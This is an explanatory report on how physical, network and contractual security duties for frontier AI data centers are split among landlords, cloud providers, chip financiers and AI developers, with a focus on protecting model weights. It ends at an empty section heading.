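# How Security Duties Are Divided Among Data-Center Owners, Cloud Providers and AI Developers

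## Who owns and runs the parts of an AI data center?

An AI data center is a building, or a group of neighboring buildings, full of computers that train and run AI models. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a directory of these sites, treats nearby buildings as one data center if they run specialized AI chips and share either an owner of the hardware or an operator of the facility. Sharing just one is enough, which matters because at many of the largest sites one company owns the building, another owns or operates the computers, and a third trains or runs its model on them.

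A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's consent. Protecting them requires guards, door locks, network filters, well-configured servers and trustworthy staff, and different companies supply different parts of this protection. Cloud providers publish a shared-responsibility model that explains which security tasks are theirs and which are the customer's. Landlords and tenants divide other tasks in their leases.

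Some people want governments to license frontier compute facilities. A company would need the license before running a site with enough computing power to train or serve the most capable AI models. The agency granting it would set security conditions, inspect the site, and withdraw the license if the company broke the conditions. No country appears to issue such a license as of December 2026, though only a full search of national laws could confirm this. Builders do need ordinary permits. For the site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* page draws on an air-permit application and a state construction filing, which cover emissions and building work.

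### The layers, from the land to the weights

Whoever controls the land and the building decides who can enter. They run the badge system, guards, cameras and loading dock, and manage the regular visits by electricians, cleaners and delivery drivers. They can admit an intruder, lock a tenant out of its own equipment, or let someone tamper with a server before it is installed. An intruder would still have to open a machine or tap a cable to steal the model weights.

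Power and cooling run on industrial control systems, also called operational technology. Someone who controls these systems can sabotage the site by switching it off or letting the machines heat up until they slow down or stop, but this doesn't give them a copy of the model. Electricity use rises and falls with the computing load, so a facility operator can guess from it when a large training run begins. Building controls have their own network, but if it connects anywhere to the servers' network, an intruder in the chiller controls has a path toward the servers.

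Racks hold the servers, and the servers hold the chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs) or custom designs such as Google's TPUs. Someone with physical access to a rack can pull out a disk, attach a probe to a circuit board or swap a part for a doctored one. A company can own thousands of chips without ever sending anyone near them. Its ownership gives it the right to sell them or take them back.

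A frontier model is too big for one chip, so engineers split it across many, which constantly exchange pieces of the model and intermediate results over the internal network. Whoever configures the network's switches can copy that traffic to another port, connect parts of the cluster that the developer wanted kept separate, or open a route to the outside. Data leaving the site or a protected zone is called egress. A thief who has found the model's weights still has to get a very large file out, either over the network or on a disk carried out of the building.

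The management plane is less familiar than the other layers but probably the most important for this report. It consists of the controllers, networks and software that start, configure and update the servers, and it is separate from the work the servers do. A typical server has a small extra computer on its main board, the baseboard management controller, which keeps working when the server is off. Technicians use it to switch the server on, install firmware or start it from a different disk image. A hostile administrator can use the same functions to start the server under an operating system of their choosing and read any unencrypted disk, or to plant altered firmware that survives the next reinstallation of the operating system.

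The term "bare metal" can therefore be misleading. A bare-metal provider rents whole physical servers to one customer without running its own virtualization layer (the software that splits a machine among several users) on them. That removes one way the provider could look inside. But the provider may still control the servers through their management controllers, in which case its staff can restart and reinstall every server even though the customer has sole use of them.

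The software sits above the management plane and includes the operating system, the drivers, the scheduler that assigns jobs, and the accounts and passwords for all of these. An administrator with full rights on a running server can ordinarily read its memory, including any model weights in use there, and can change which jobs run and what the logs record. Developers often bring their own tools to this layer. For example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent years on an orchestration layer that assigns work to different chips at different cloud providers, according to its IPO prospectus as reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

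The last part is the model's weights, the numbers it calculates with. Anyone who can read them in usable form controls them, and a copy works as well as the original. A developer whose weights are copied still has its own, so it may not notice, and it cannot get the copy back. Encryption protects a stored file as long as the key stays secret, but the chip has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them. At some point, therefore, every host has the weights in its building in a form that somebody might read.

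Which company controls each layer matters because a party that controls a lower layer can generally weaken the protections above it. A contract may give the developer sole control of the software and the weights, but that promise offers less protection if another company's technicians can reboot the servers at will.

### Six ways to divide the layers

| Arrangement | Current example | Building | Chips | Day-to-day operator | Whose model |
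|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer owns and runs everything | Colossus 2, Memphis, where SpaceX trains Grok 5 | SpaceX | SpaceX | SpaceX | SpaceX |
| Large cloud in its own building | New Carlisle | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Large cloud in a leased building | Stargate Abilene, Texas | Crusoe and its investors, on Lancium's campus | Oracle | Oracle, for the machines | OpenAI |
| Neocloud in a leased building | TensorWave's AMD clusters | Landlords not named | TensorWave deploys them | TensorWave | OpenAI |
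| Developer's own machines in colocation | SpaceX's chips in Atlanta | QTS | SpaceX | QTS for the site, SpaceX for the machines | SpaceX |
| Financing vehicle owns the chips and leases them out | Anthropic's TPUs at Fluidstack-based sites | Varies by site | Vehicle that an Apollo unit owns | Fluidstack, for the site | Anthropic |

The first two examples, Colossus 2 and New Carlisle, are also the two largest sites in the directory, where Epoch AI puts them at 1,246 and 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment. The evidence for two of the other examples is incomplete. A neocloud is a provider that mainly rents out AI chips, often from leased buildings. TensorWave fits the first part of that description. According to the *OpenAI* page on Baxtel, a commercial data-center directory, it signed a six-year deal in November 2026 to deploy and operate 457 megawatts of AMD hardware at several American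 sites, with OpenAI as the only tenant. Baxtel's summary does not name any landlords, so it is an assumption that the buildings are leased. The Atlanta entry is based on a map by Globaia, which lists about 12,400 Nvidia chips owned by SpaceX at a site named after QTS, a colocation company. Colocation means renting space, power, cooling and physical security for one's own equipment. Globaia does not describe the contract.

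A company can fit more than one row. SpaceX runs Colossus 2 for itself and also rents part of it out. Anthropic buys computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter analysis of company filings by Cape Fear Advisors, also lists a deal reported at $6.8 billion with the neocloud CoreWeave and a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts at TeraWulf's Kentucky campus, for delivery in 2027 and 2028. A developer has to put a copy of a model's weights at each site that runs it. A thief needs only one copy, so a developer with many hosts depends on the security of the least careful one.

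### Abilene, where the chain is long

Stargate is the building program that OpenAI announced in January 2025 with SoftBank, Oracle and the investor MGX. Its first site is on a campus of the company Lancium in north Abilene. Crusoe, an AI infrastructure company, built eight data-center buildings there and leases them to Oracle, which runs the capacity for OpenAI. Crusoe (2025) announced a $15 billion joint venture with funds of the asset manager Blue Owl and with Primary Digital Infrastructure, a data-center investment firm, to finance all eight buildings. When the partners announced the first stage, a $3.4 billion venture for two buildings, a large company had already leased both in full. Data Center Dynamics noted earlier reports that this tenant was Oracle.

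OpenAI's model runs on Oracle's chips, in buildings that belong to a venture of Crusoe and its financiers, on Lancium's campus. It is harder to establish who runs the cooling plant and employs the guards. Epoch AI describes Oracle as the owner of the chips but names no facility operator. Baxtel lists OpenAI as the operating company at the top of its entry but says further down that Oracle runs the capacity. Crusoe is the most likely operator of the building systems. Both directories specialize in such sites, so an inspector would probably also struggle to identify the operator.

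The buildings also opened in stages. Epoch AI estimates that the first was running in late September 2025, when satellite images still showed trucks and construction equipment at the second, and that the last two came into use around November 1, 2026. The site now has 824 megawatts of computing equipment. Crusoe had about 3,000 people a day working there in May 2025 and expected nearly 5,000. For more than a year, machines were running next to a construction site with a changing workforce that neither OpenAI nor Oracle had hired directly, as far as anyone has disclosed. It is unknown how well fences and badge checks separated the construction site from the running machines.

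In March 2026 Oracle and OpenAI dropped plans to expand the campus, and Microsoft leased the two expansion buildings from Crusoe, which now serves two cloud companies on neighboring sites. The Abilene arrangement does not hold across Stargate. Based on 2025 announcements, Epoch AI expects SoftBank to own the hardware at the sites in Ohio and in Milam County, Texas, and Oracle to own it at the rest. In August 2026 OpenAI also leased a 10-gigawatt campus directly from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). OpenAI will therefore deal with different companies at different sites.

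### Chips that belong to financiers

Chips have become expensive enough that investors now buy them and lease them out, much as they do with aircraft. In June 2026, the asset manager Apollo announced a platform with the chip designer Broadcom and the investment firm Blackstone (Apollo, 2026). Its first transaction, worth $35 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of computing for Anthropic at sites that use Fluidstack, a data-center company.

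*标杆“芯片融资”交易*, 董's Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting, describes how the deal works. The partners set up a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only for this deal. It raises money, buys TPUs that Google developed, and leases them to Anthropic, whose rent repays the lenders. The debt comes in tranches of $6 billion, $24 billion and $4.5 billion. Atlas SP Partners, an Apollo unit, put in $800 million of equity, which in effect makes it the owner of the vehicle and therefore of the chips. If Anthropic misses its payments for a certain period, the vehicle sells the chips, and Broadcom covers any shortfall for holders of the two larger, safer tranches.

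A larger vehicle followed on October 26. It will buy Broadcom accelerators and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027, according to Broadcom's press release *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). A financing company will hold title to part of the internal network as well as the accelerators. Broadcom will also lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips, and Anthropic lists the loan in its IPO filing as a source of potential conflicts of interest, according to Dina (2026), *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*, citing Reuters.

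These arrangements don't give bankers login access to the servers. The vehicle's owners have no evident reason to touch the servers while the rent is paid, so they have little effect on everyday security unless something goes wrong. In a forced sale, for example, people acting for the owner would enter the building and remove the equipment. Accelerators lose the contents of their working memory when the power goes off, but disks in the same racks keep the developer's data. The announcements don't specify whether the vehicles own those disks or who would erase them before a sale.

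Anthropic's wider strategy, which it calls Anthropic Direct, mostly does not involve ownership. Partners find the land and power and manage the data centers, and Anthropic leases what it needs from them, Forlini reported. The company's first such facility began operating in 2026, with Fluidstack providing development and operations services, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). The title compares the $482 million Anthropic spent on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 with the $321.4 billion in leases it had signed by June 30 that had yet to begin. Anthropic Direct removes the cloud provider and its administrators from the chain and puts a facility contractor and a chip lessor in the provider's place.

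### Anthropic inside SpaceX's clusters

On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would take all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, but gave no price or end date. SpaceX disclosed both two weeks later in the prospectus for its share offering. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, with a lower fee in May and June while the capacity came online (passage reproduced in Willison, 2026). Either side could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg Law reported the total in *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

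According to the same passage of the prospectus, SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2. Grok competes with Claude, so Anthropic rents from a rival developer that also trains its own model at one of the two sites. SpaceX had trouble using Colossus 1 for Grok because of slow connections to two campuses more than ten miles away and a mixture of chip generations, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). If Anthropic does have all of Colossus 1 to itself, the two companies' machines are easier to keep apart there.

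The terms have since changed. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which compares the two companies' filings, Anthropic had agreed by October to pay up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029. That comes to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, two and a half times the June rate. Neither side can give notice before January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. The 90-day clause then applies again, so the earliest exits are in early April and at the end of May. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a later reading of Anthropic's amended filing, points out that this capacity could end before the longer-term capacity meant to replace it arrives.

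AI developers sometimes rent computing from their competitors. Anthropic's prospectus warns that its main cloud suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also compete with it and may learn about its business and computing needs from the relationship. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal* (2026) reported that in July Anthropic was in early talks to rent from Meta, another developer of language models. SpaceX has a strong commercial reason to leave its tenants' data alone, because renting computing to Anthropic and Google now brings in more than half of its revenue, according to Udinmwen's *'Sell compute because we can't compete'* (2026). That incentive does less to restrain a single employee with the right password, or a foreign intelligence service that has stolen one.

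Outsiders lack the facts needed to judge how exposed Anthropic is. SpaceX told Securities and Exchange Commission staff on June 1 that the rules did not require it to file the contracts, because it had made them in the ordinary course of business and either party could end them on 90 days' notice. The companies' public summaries cover money, capacity and exit terms.

They do not settle who controls the management plane. The contracts are called "Cloud Services Agreements", which suggests that SpaceX runs the machines and keeps the management controllers, as cloud providers normally do. But Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, called the deal a 180-day lease, which could equally mean that Anthropic's engineers took over whole halls of bare-metal servers, including the controllers. In the first case, SpaceX administrators could restart the servers that hold Claude and reinstall their software. In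 the second, SpaceX would mainly control the building, the electricity supply and physical access to the racks. It is also unclear whether the two companies' networks at Colossus 2 share any switches.

Anthropic's model weights are very probably there. Soon after signing, Anthropic raised the usage limits on its programming interface and on Claude Code, its coding tool. This suggests that the rented chips answer customers' requests, which they can do only with a working copy of the model. Another gap is what happens to those copies when Anthropic leaves. SpaceX told the SEC staff that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or go to its own models, so the next user of a given disk could be another customer or the Grok team. If Anthropic encrypted everything and destroys the keys, neither could use the leftover files. Otherwise someone has to wipe or shred the disks, and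 someone else should check that it was done.

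## What does the cloud shared-responsibility model ask of each party?

Cloud providers wrote their shared-responsibility models for ordinary businesses that rent servers and storage, and added AI later. A frontier developer has more at stake than most of those customers because it has model weights to protect.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, calls its own part security "of" the cloud and the customer's part security "in" the cloud. According to AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, the company looks after the buildings, the hardware, the network and the virtualization layer. The customer looks after its data and applications, the operating system it runs on a rented machine, and the firewall settings around that machine.

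AWS and its customers share some tasks. AWS patches its infrastructure while the customer patches its own operating system, and each trains its own staff. But physical security is an inherited control, which means the customer relies on AWS for all of it. The customer reads AWS's compliance documents and can give them to its auditors as evidence.

### From rented machines to finished software

A customer's share of the security work depends on what it rents. On EC2, AWS's machine-rental service, the customer configures and maintains nearly everything above the virtualization layer. On a managed platform such as the S3 storage service, AWS also runs the operating system and the platform, and the customer decides who may read its data and how to encrypt it. With finished software, such as Google's Workspace office programs, the provider does most of the security work.

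According to Google Cloud, the provider is always responsible for the underlying network and infrastructure, and the customer for its data and access policies. Microsoft similarly lists data, endpoints (the devices people connect from), accounts and access management as responsibilities the customer always keeps.

When a developer rents machines, its AI model weights count as customer data. The developer is responsible if someone steals an engineer's password and downloads the weights, and the provider is responsible if an intruder plants a doctored server in the rack. The shared-responsibility model handles such cases reasonably well, but it is based on the assumption that the provider is trustworthy. Although the developer is responsible for its weights, it cannot stop a provider's administrator from reading them on a running server unless it uses something like confidential computing.

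Google has also criticized the model, saying it "stops short of helping cloud customers achieve better security outcomes". By Google's account, misconfiguration causes most cloud breaches, and customers struggle to keep up with constantly changing services. It adds that the two sides' duties "aren't easily defined" during an incident, and that it is hard to know who must counter sophisticated, persistent attackers. Godfrey of Google Cloud told ITPro, in *Shared fate vs shared responsibility*, that the boundaries are too rigid and can lead to security gaps.

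Google calls its alternative "shared fate". It gives customers ready-made configurations with the security settings already on, tools that look for threats and enforce policies, and a program through which they can send data about their security to the insurers Munich Re and Allianz to get a quote. Despite the name, Google doesn't offer to pay a customer's losses after a breach; the insurers would. Google also sells many of the tools it recommends.

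Shared fate probably helps a small company more than a frontier developer, which has its own security engineers and needs templates less. The frontier developer still faces all the problems with incidents and persistent attackers, but Google's remedies mostly address misconfiguration.

### Where the AI versions put the weights

Microsoft's shared-responsibility model for AI divides an AI service into three layers. The platform runs the AI model, the application connects it to users and other software, and the usage layer covers what people do with it. Microsoft includes protecting the model's weights in the platform layer. Responsibility for a task generally goes to whoever performs it.

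Under that rule, the division of duties depends on the service. When a customer brings its own model to rented Azure machines, the customer secures that model, according to a Microsoft e-book. When it uses a model that Microsoft hosts, Microsoft secures the hosting. Microsoft advises companies that buy AI to start with finished products like Copilot, and says only organizations with deep expertise should build their own models.

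The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards organization OASIS Open, published its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* in May 2026. The reviewers included people from Amazon, Google and Anthropic. The framework has five layers and eight roles, and its main principle is that each component should have exactly one accountable party. In one worked example, a chatbot leaks personal data after an attacker slips instructions into its input. The model provider is accountable for the model's weakness to such attacks, the cloud provider for keeping tenants apart, the application developer for the missing safeguards, and the organization using the chatbot for deciding what data it could reach.

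The framework has no similar example for a stolen model, and its text never mentions weights. The closest it comes is a sample prompt that readers can give an AI system to work out who owns risks such as "Model Theft".

CoSAI doesn't quite keep to its principle on infrastructure either. The model provider must secure the training infrastructure, the company serving the model must secure the "underlying infrastructure", and the platform provider must secure infrastructure against unauthorized access. This overlap is harmless if one company does all three jobs. At Abilene, where Oracle runs the machines for OpenAI, at least two companies could claim the duty or each leave it to the other. However, a table in the appendix lists the cloud provider as accountable for computing infrastructure, with the model provider in support.

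CoSAI's summary table has a similar problem. For rented infrastructure, it labels the platform layer "customer-owned" in the customer's row and "provider-managed" in the provider's row. These labels conflict because CoSAI defines "customer-owned" as giving the customer full accountability and "provider-managed" as meaning that the provider owns and operates the layer. The appendix clarifies that the customer runs the operating system, the model-serving software and the monitoring, while the provider runs the computing hardware, storage and network.

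The *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, is more detailed. It lists 243 control objectives in 18 domains, defines five roles and has an ownership category that divides controls among four types of provider. The June 2026 update includes a Model Security domain with 13 controls that cover the integrity of models, the protection of weights and the security of running models, according to Virtualization Review (2026). The matrix is the only one of the three that treats protecting weights as a control in its own right.

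The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) directs auditors to check whether a cloud provider monitors for hardware tampering, attempts to break out of a virtual machine, and access across tenant boundaries. These are among the attacks that a developer can't easily see from inside its rented machines.

| Framework | Roles | Weights | Facility owner |
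|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's AI version | The AI provider and the customer | In the AI platform layer; whoever performs the task secures them | No role |
| CoSAI | Eight, including model provider, model serving and AI platform provider | No mention | No role; the AI platform provider has the physical infrastructure |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Model provider, orchestrated service provider, application provider, cloud service provider, AI customer | Controls in the Model Security domain | No role; the cloud service provider delivers the infrastructure |

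None of the three has a role for a company that only owns the building. The Cloud Security Alliance's matrix comes closest because, as the security vendor Tripwire notes, it links controls to layers that include a physical one. But someone applying the matrix to a leased site would have to treat the landlord as a supplier of the cloud provider.

### One neocloud's matrix, row by row

Nscale, a British neocloud, publishes a responsibility matrix, a table showing which party must carry out each security control. Its *Shared Responsibility Model* covers three services: serverless inference, in which customers send queries to a model that Nscale runs; fine-tuning, in which they train an existing model further on their own data; and dataset storage.

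In Nscale's table of responsibilities, the row for weights is labeled "Base model weights & updates". Nscale is responsible for these in inference and fine-tuning, and the row doesn't apply to datasets. This makes sense because Nscale hosts the base model and customers never handle the file. But fine-tuning produces new weights, which have no row of their own. They might count as "output data", whose retention and privacy Nscale leaves to the customer.

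Nscale is also responsible for network security in all three services, which is listed in the same table row as protection against floods of traffic meant to knock a service offline. Customers share the duty to encrypt data in transit. For preventing the theft of model weights, limits on outgoing traffic matter more than flood protection, because a thief has to move the weights out of the network. Those limits presumably fall under network security, but the row has no further description.

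In Nscale's shared-responsibility matrix, Nscale is responsible for the graphics processors and the virtualization layer for inference and fine-tuning; this category doesn't apply to datasets. Nscale is responsible for the physical site for all three services. It defines this as meaning that it "implements, operates, and assures" the control. If Nscale leases the building, the landlord's guards and technicians may be doing part of that work, but a customer can't tell from the matrix whether there is a landlord.

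Two other rows would matter after a theft. Nscale and the customer share responsibility for incident response and notification, but the row gives no detail on who must tell whom or how fast. The customer alone is responsible for regulatory and legal compliance, so it could have to prove to a regulator that a site is secure even though Nscale holds all the physical controls.

The matrix covers only Nscale's AI services. Compute, networking and storage have "separate boundaries", and customers must write to the help desk to learn about them. Nscale's cloud includes these products. Computacenter, a reseller, offers it to the British public sector in forms ranging "from bare metal to PaaS" (managed platforms), according to its *AI Platform As A Service on Nscale Sovereign AI Cloud*. A developer that wants to train or run its own frontier model would most likely rent compute, networking and storage,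 so the published matrix omits the division of duties it most needs to know.

### Renting the machines or handing over the model

A developer can rent machines in someone else's data center and run its model there itself, or it can give a cloud provider a copy of the weights to run for the provider's own customers. The two-party model fits the first arrangement better than the second.

CoreWeave, one of Anthropic's suppliers, documents the first kind in some detail. It rents out bare-metal servers, called nodes, through a managed version of Kubernetes, which is software that assigns work to machines. CoreWeave handles everything up to a healthy, tested node, including the operating system image, drivers, internal network and storage systems. The customer runs its own workloads on the nodes, sets access rules inside its cluster, and manages the contents of its storage.

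On an ordinary EC2 machine, the customer maintains the operating system. On CoreWeave's nodes, the customer chooses from operating-system images that CoreWeave publishes and maintains. A customer with exclusive use of whole physical servers can therefore control less of the software than a customer using part of a shared one.

CoreWeave also keeps access to the servers at a level below the customer's operating system. Each node has a data processing unit, a network card with its own processor and operating system. According to CoreWeave's security documentation, these cards start the servers over the network and enforce security rules independently of the customer's operating system. They let CoreWeave separate tenants without a virtualization layer and keep control of part of the management plane. The clusters also come by default with security software from another company, CrowdStrike.

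CoreWeave says it lets employees access customer data only for critical operations, so they must sometimes be able to reach it. The developer looks after its own weights by encrypting them, choosing which of its staff can read them and deciding when to delete them, but it still depends on CoreWeave's image, drivers and staff while the model is running.

Crusoe's *Shared Responsibility Model* is similar. For customers of its managed Kubernetes service, Crusoe is responsible for the data centers, power, cooling and bare-metal provisioning, and tells them "You never touch hardware." In Abilene, however, Crusoe leases buildings to Oracle, and its duties as landlord depend on the lease.

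Bedrock, an AWS service through which businesses use models from many developers, follows the second arrangement. AWS gives each developer's models a dedicated deployment account inside its own systems, and the developer can't access that account, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. This reassures businesses that the developer isn't reading their prompts, but it also means the developer can't log in to check the copy of its weights stored there.

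In guidance for businesses that build on Bedrock, AWS says that the model's provider "controls the pre-trained model". This makes sense as a contrast with the customer, who controls only its application and data, but it doesn't mean that the developer controls the stored copy. If someone stole the weights from a deployment account, the failure would most naturally be AWS's responsibility, because AWS handles incidents that affect the service itself, according to its *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock*.

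The published division of duties for Bedrock is between AWS and the businesses that use the service. The model's developer is a supplier, and a separate contract sets the terms on which it hands over its weights. CoSAI classes Bedrock as a managed platform and puts both the computing and the model under a single "provider," noting that the model part may vary with licensing. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security professionals, published a version with separate roles for the model's developer, the platform and the customer. If the developer rents from a cloud provider, the ordinary cloud shared-responsibility model applies between them. That covers a developer on rented machines, but on Bedrock the platform holds the weights, and ISACA's list of platform duties is mostly about applications and customer data.

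Developers have bargaining power with cloud providers. According to AWS's *Data retention*, some make human review by Amazon a condition of offering their models on Bedrock, so their agreements with AWS affect its customers. A developer could use the same bargaining power to limit which AWS employees can read its weights, or to require notice of a break-in within hours. Some may have done so, but the terms would be in private contracts.

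### What binds the parties

A provider's shared-responsibility page describes who does what, but it creates a duty only if a contract adopts it. CoreWeave publishes its *Shared Responsibility Model* with its terms of service but calls it "a tool to help communicate" the division of work. In a training module made with AWS, Salesforce notes that service agreements and privacy policies govern the use of AWS. Microsoft likewise points to its Data Protection Addendum and Product Terms for the rules on customer data. A large developer will usually negotiate its own contract, which may divide the work differently from the public page.

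The industry frameworks don't fill this gap. CoSAI leaves penalties, liability and repairs to laws and contracts, and advises organizations to settle them with each vendor. Its framework isn't a formal standard either. By contrast, an outside security standard applies to companies that process card payments. Google publishes a separate matrix showing how it and its customers divide that standard's requirements, and an auditor can hold a company to that division.

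The cloud providers' models also leave out the facility owner. AWS takes on the physical security of the facilities where its services run, and CoreWeave promises to keep "our physical data centers" secure, but neither distinguishes buildings it owns from buildings it leases. This can be convenient for a customer, which has only one company to complain to. In a leased building, though, the provider also depends on its landlord for security, and the customer inherits the landlord's controls through the provider.

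Some data-center landlords publish their own shared-responsibility models. Equinix's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes a colocation customer responsible for most of the computing equipment and software, and for removing its own data. If that customer is a neocloud serving an AI developer, the developer would have no agreement with Equinix. It would have the neocloud's shared-responsibility page, which treats the building as the neocloud's job.

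Cloud providers pass some duties on to their suppliers. Nscale's *Sub-processors*, for example, sets requirements for outside companies that handle personal data in customers' files. A landlord that supplies only space, power and guards wouldn't normally handle such data, and model weights aren't normally personal data. The guards' duties therefore come from the cloud provider's lease, which the developer may never have seen.

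## What do colocation leases leave to the landlord and to the tenant?

A developer that rents from a neocloud may be unable to read the lease for the space that houses its servers. The lease policies of STACK (2025), a data-center landlord, let each side show the lease only to its own employees, agents and professional advisers, unless the other side agrees or the law requires disclosure. Equinix treats the terms of its colocation contracts as its own confidential information. A few contracts have still become public through securities filings, freedom-of-information requests and sales to governments, some with important parts blacked out.

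### How the agreements are built

In ordinary colocation, a customer rents a cage or a few cabinets in a shared building. A master agreement sets the general terms, such as liability and confidentiality. The customer then places an order under it for each site, and a schedule sets the service levels, the standards for power, cooling and connections that the operator promises to meet. *Structuring the next generation of data centre tenant agreements* (2026), an article by the law firm BCLP, reports that tenants with sites in several countries increasingly use this structure to avoid renegotiating everything each time. The master agreement also covers security standards, so one weak clause can apply at every site.

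Equinix's terms for US federal customers grant a license to use space, which gives fewer rights than a lease. Equinix decides where in the building the customer's space will be, and the customer can't sublicense it without consent. Where Equinix rents the building, the contract ranks below Equinix's own lease, so customers depend on a landlord with whom they have no contract.

A company can instead lease a whole building, as CoreWeave did in August 2025. The lease, included in Applied Digital's *Form 8-K/A* (2025), a securities filing, covers six data halls of 25 megawatts each. The landlord is an Applied Digital subsidiary that rents the land from a sister company. CoreWeave may let its own customers install machines in the halls without asking the landlord, so the landlord may not know whose equipment is there.

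The parties to a whole-building lease also have to decide who runs the building. *Data Center Lease Considerations* (Bishop and Kuschel, 2026) describes several models. The landlord can maintain everything except the tenant's property, or maintain only the structure and building systems while the tenant maintains its own halls. CoreWeave's lease is close to the second model, with the landlord maintaining the cooling, backup power, fire suppression and access control. Some tenants take over nearly everything once the shell is built, mainly to keep the landlord out. Others are responsible for maintenance under the lease but hire a company affiliated with the landlord to do it, so the landlord's people may still be inside.

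### The usual split

According to BCLP, the landlord is responsible for the physical environment and core infrastructure, and the tenant for its servers and the AI models running on them. This division is straightforward if the tenant built the models, but if the tenant is a neocloud, the lease makes it responsible for models that belong to someone else.

The British government gives similar advice in separate guidance for users and owners of data centers, last updated in February 2023. Its authors are the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which advises on physical and personnel security, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In the version for owners, NPSA says that the operator is responsible for the perimeter, site and building in most arrangements. In the version for users, NPSA's *Data centre security* (2023) tells data owners that they remain responsible for managing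 the risks to their information, whatever type of data center they choose. It also rates how much control they keep in each type:

| Aspect | Own data center | Colocation | Managed hosting | Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who occupies the data hall | High | None | None | None |
| Running building services | High | None | None | None |
| Access to the data owner's equipment | High | Medium | None | None |
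| Physical and personnel security procedures | High | Low | None | None |
| Cyber security | High | Medium | None | None |

Each rating covers one customer dealing with one operator. When a developer rents from a neocloud in a shared building, the cloud column applies to the developer and the colocation column applies to the neocloud. The developer has no control over who can reach the machines, and the neocloud has only medium control.

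The landlord's and tenant's duties overlap inside the data hall. NPSA's *Data Centre Security* (2022), a two-page summary for owners' senior leaders, makes operators responsible for the security of the hall. The matching summary for users, which has the same title and year, makes customers responsible for having enough controls on who can reach their networking equipment. It also suggests that they consider adding their own detection equipment at the rack, room or hall. This overlap improves protection, provided that neither side skips its own controls because it expects the other to have them. The guidance is only advisory, so a contract has to settle the details.

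### Who can reach the machines

Landlords control entry mainly through a list that the tenant maintains. At STACK, up to three people chosen by the tenant can add and remove names in the landlord's online portal. Listed people get in with a permanent photo card, or with a temporary card after showing government ID. The tenant's other guests need an escort, who can bring up to five guests at a time. The landlord's guards check the cards, but they rely on the tenant to tell them when someone's status changes. STACK can ask the tenant to validate the list. If STACK doesn't ask, a dismissed contractor could stay on it for months. Someone who stole a portal login might also be able to add a name.

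The rules for the landlord's own staff are less clear. STACK makes them register when they enter the data center, but its policies don't specify when they may go into a tenant's space. Under its lease, CoreWeave has access at all hours, and the landlord must provide round-the-clock guards, keycard locks and video surveillance. Applied Digital blacked out the clause on its own access, leaving only a reference to an unpublished schedule. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a cooling technician needs an escort to walk between the racks.

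Tenants also ask the landlord's technicians to work on their machines, a service called "remote hands". Equinix's version, Smart Hands, covers visual and physical work such as unpacking, moving and labeling servers and connecting cables. Equinix's terms exclude access to customer data from this service, but a technician who unpacks a server or plugs in a cable has a good opportunity to tamper with it. Equinix may also use subcontractors for any of its duties, although it remains liable for their work. Hardware could also be tampered with on delivery at STACK, which receives and stores tenants' shipments unless they choose to collect them directly. A developer worried about tampering would want its own staff to receive the servers and watch any work on them.

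### Cameras, notices and audits

According to the Equinix security FAQ, Equinix puts a camera inside a customer's cage, facing the door, and keeps the footage for a period that varies by site. After a theft, the customer would need recordings held by the operator, whose own staff might be among the suspects. The customer can reduce this dependence by adding its own cameras and door sensors.

Equinix's federal terms promise to tell a customer about actual or attempted unauthorized access to its space within 24 hours of discovery, or as soon as practical. For other incidents that affect the service, such as a power failure, the target is to notify the customer within 30 minutes and give updates at least every two hours. An intruder who copied a disk could be far away before the customer heard of the break-in. Equinix doesn't monitor the customer's equipment or the cross-connects that link it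 to other parties in the building, so the customer has to notice if someone sends model weights out over one of those links.

Audit rights can be narrow too. Equinix's (2020) contract with Transport for London, the city's transport authority, lets the customer audit once in any twelve months, on an agreed date and at its own expense. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the auditors can only visit the site and review records that Equinix already keeps. Regulators can take part if they have jurisdiction over the customer. If a neocloud were the customer, a regulator that licensed only the developer would have no right to enter under such a clause and would need separate legal authority.

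Customers can rely on outside certificates instead, but Equinix chooses which audits to commission and provides the reports for the customer's sole use, so a neocloud might need permission to share one with a developer. CoreWeave's landlord has six months after the first hall's start date to obtain its security certificates, so machines could be running before an outside auditor has certified the building's security.

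### New owners, lenders and operators

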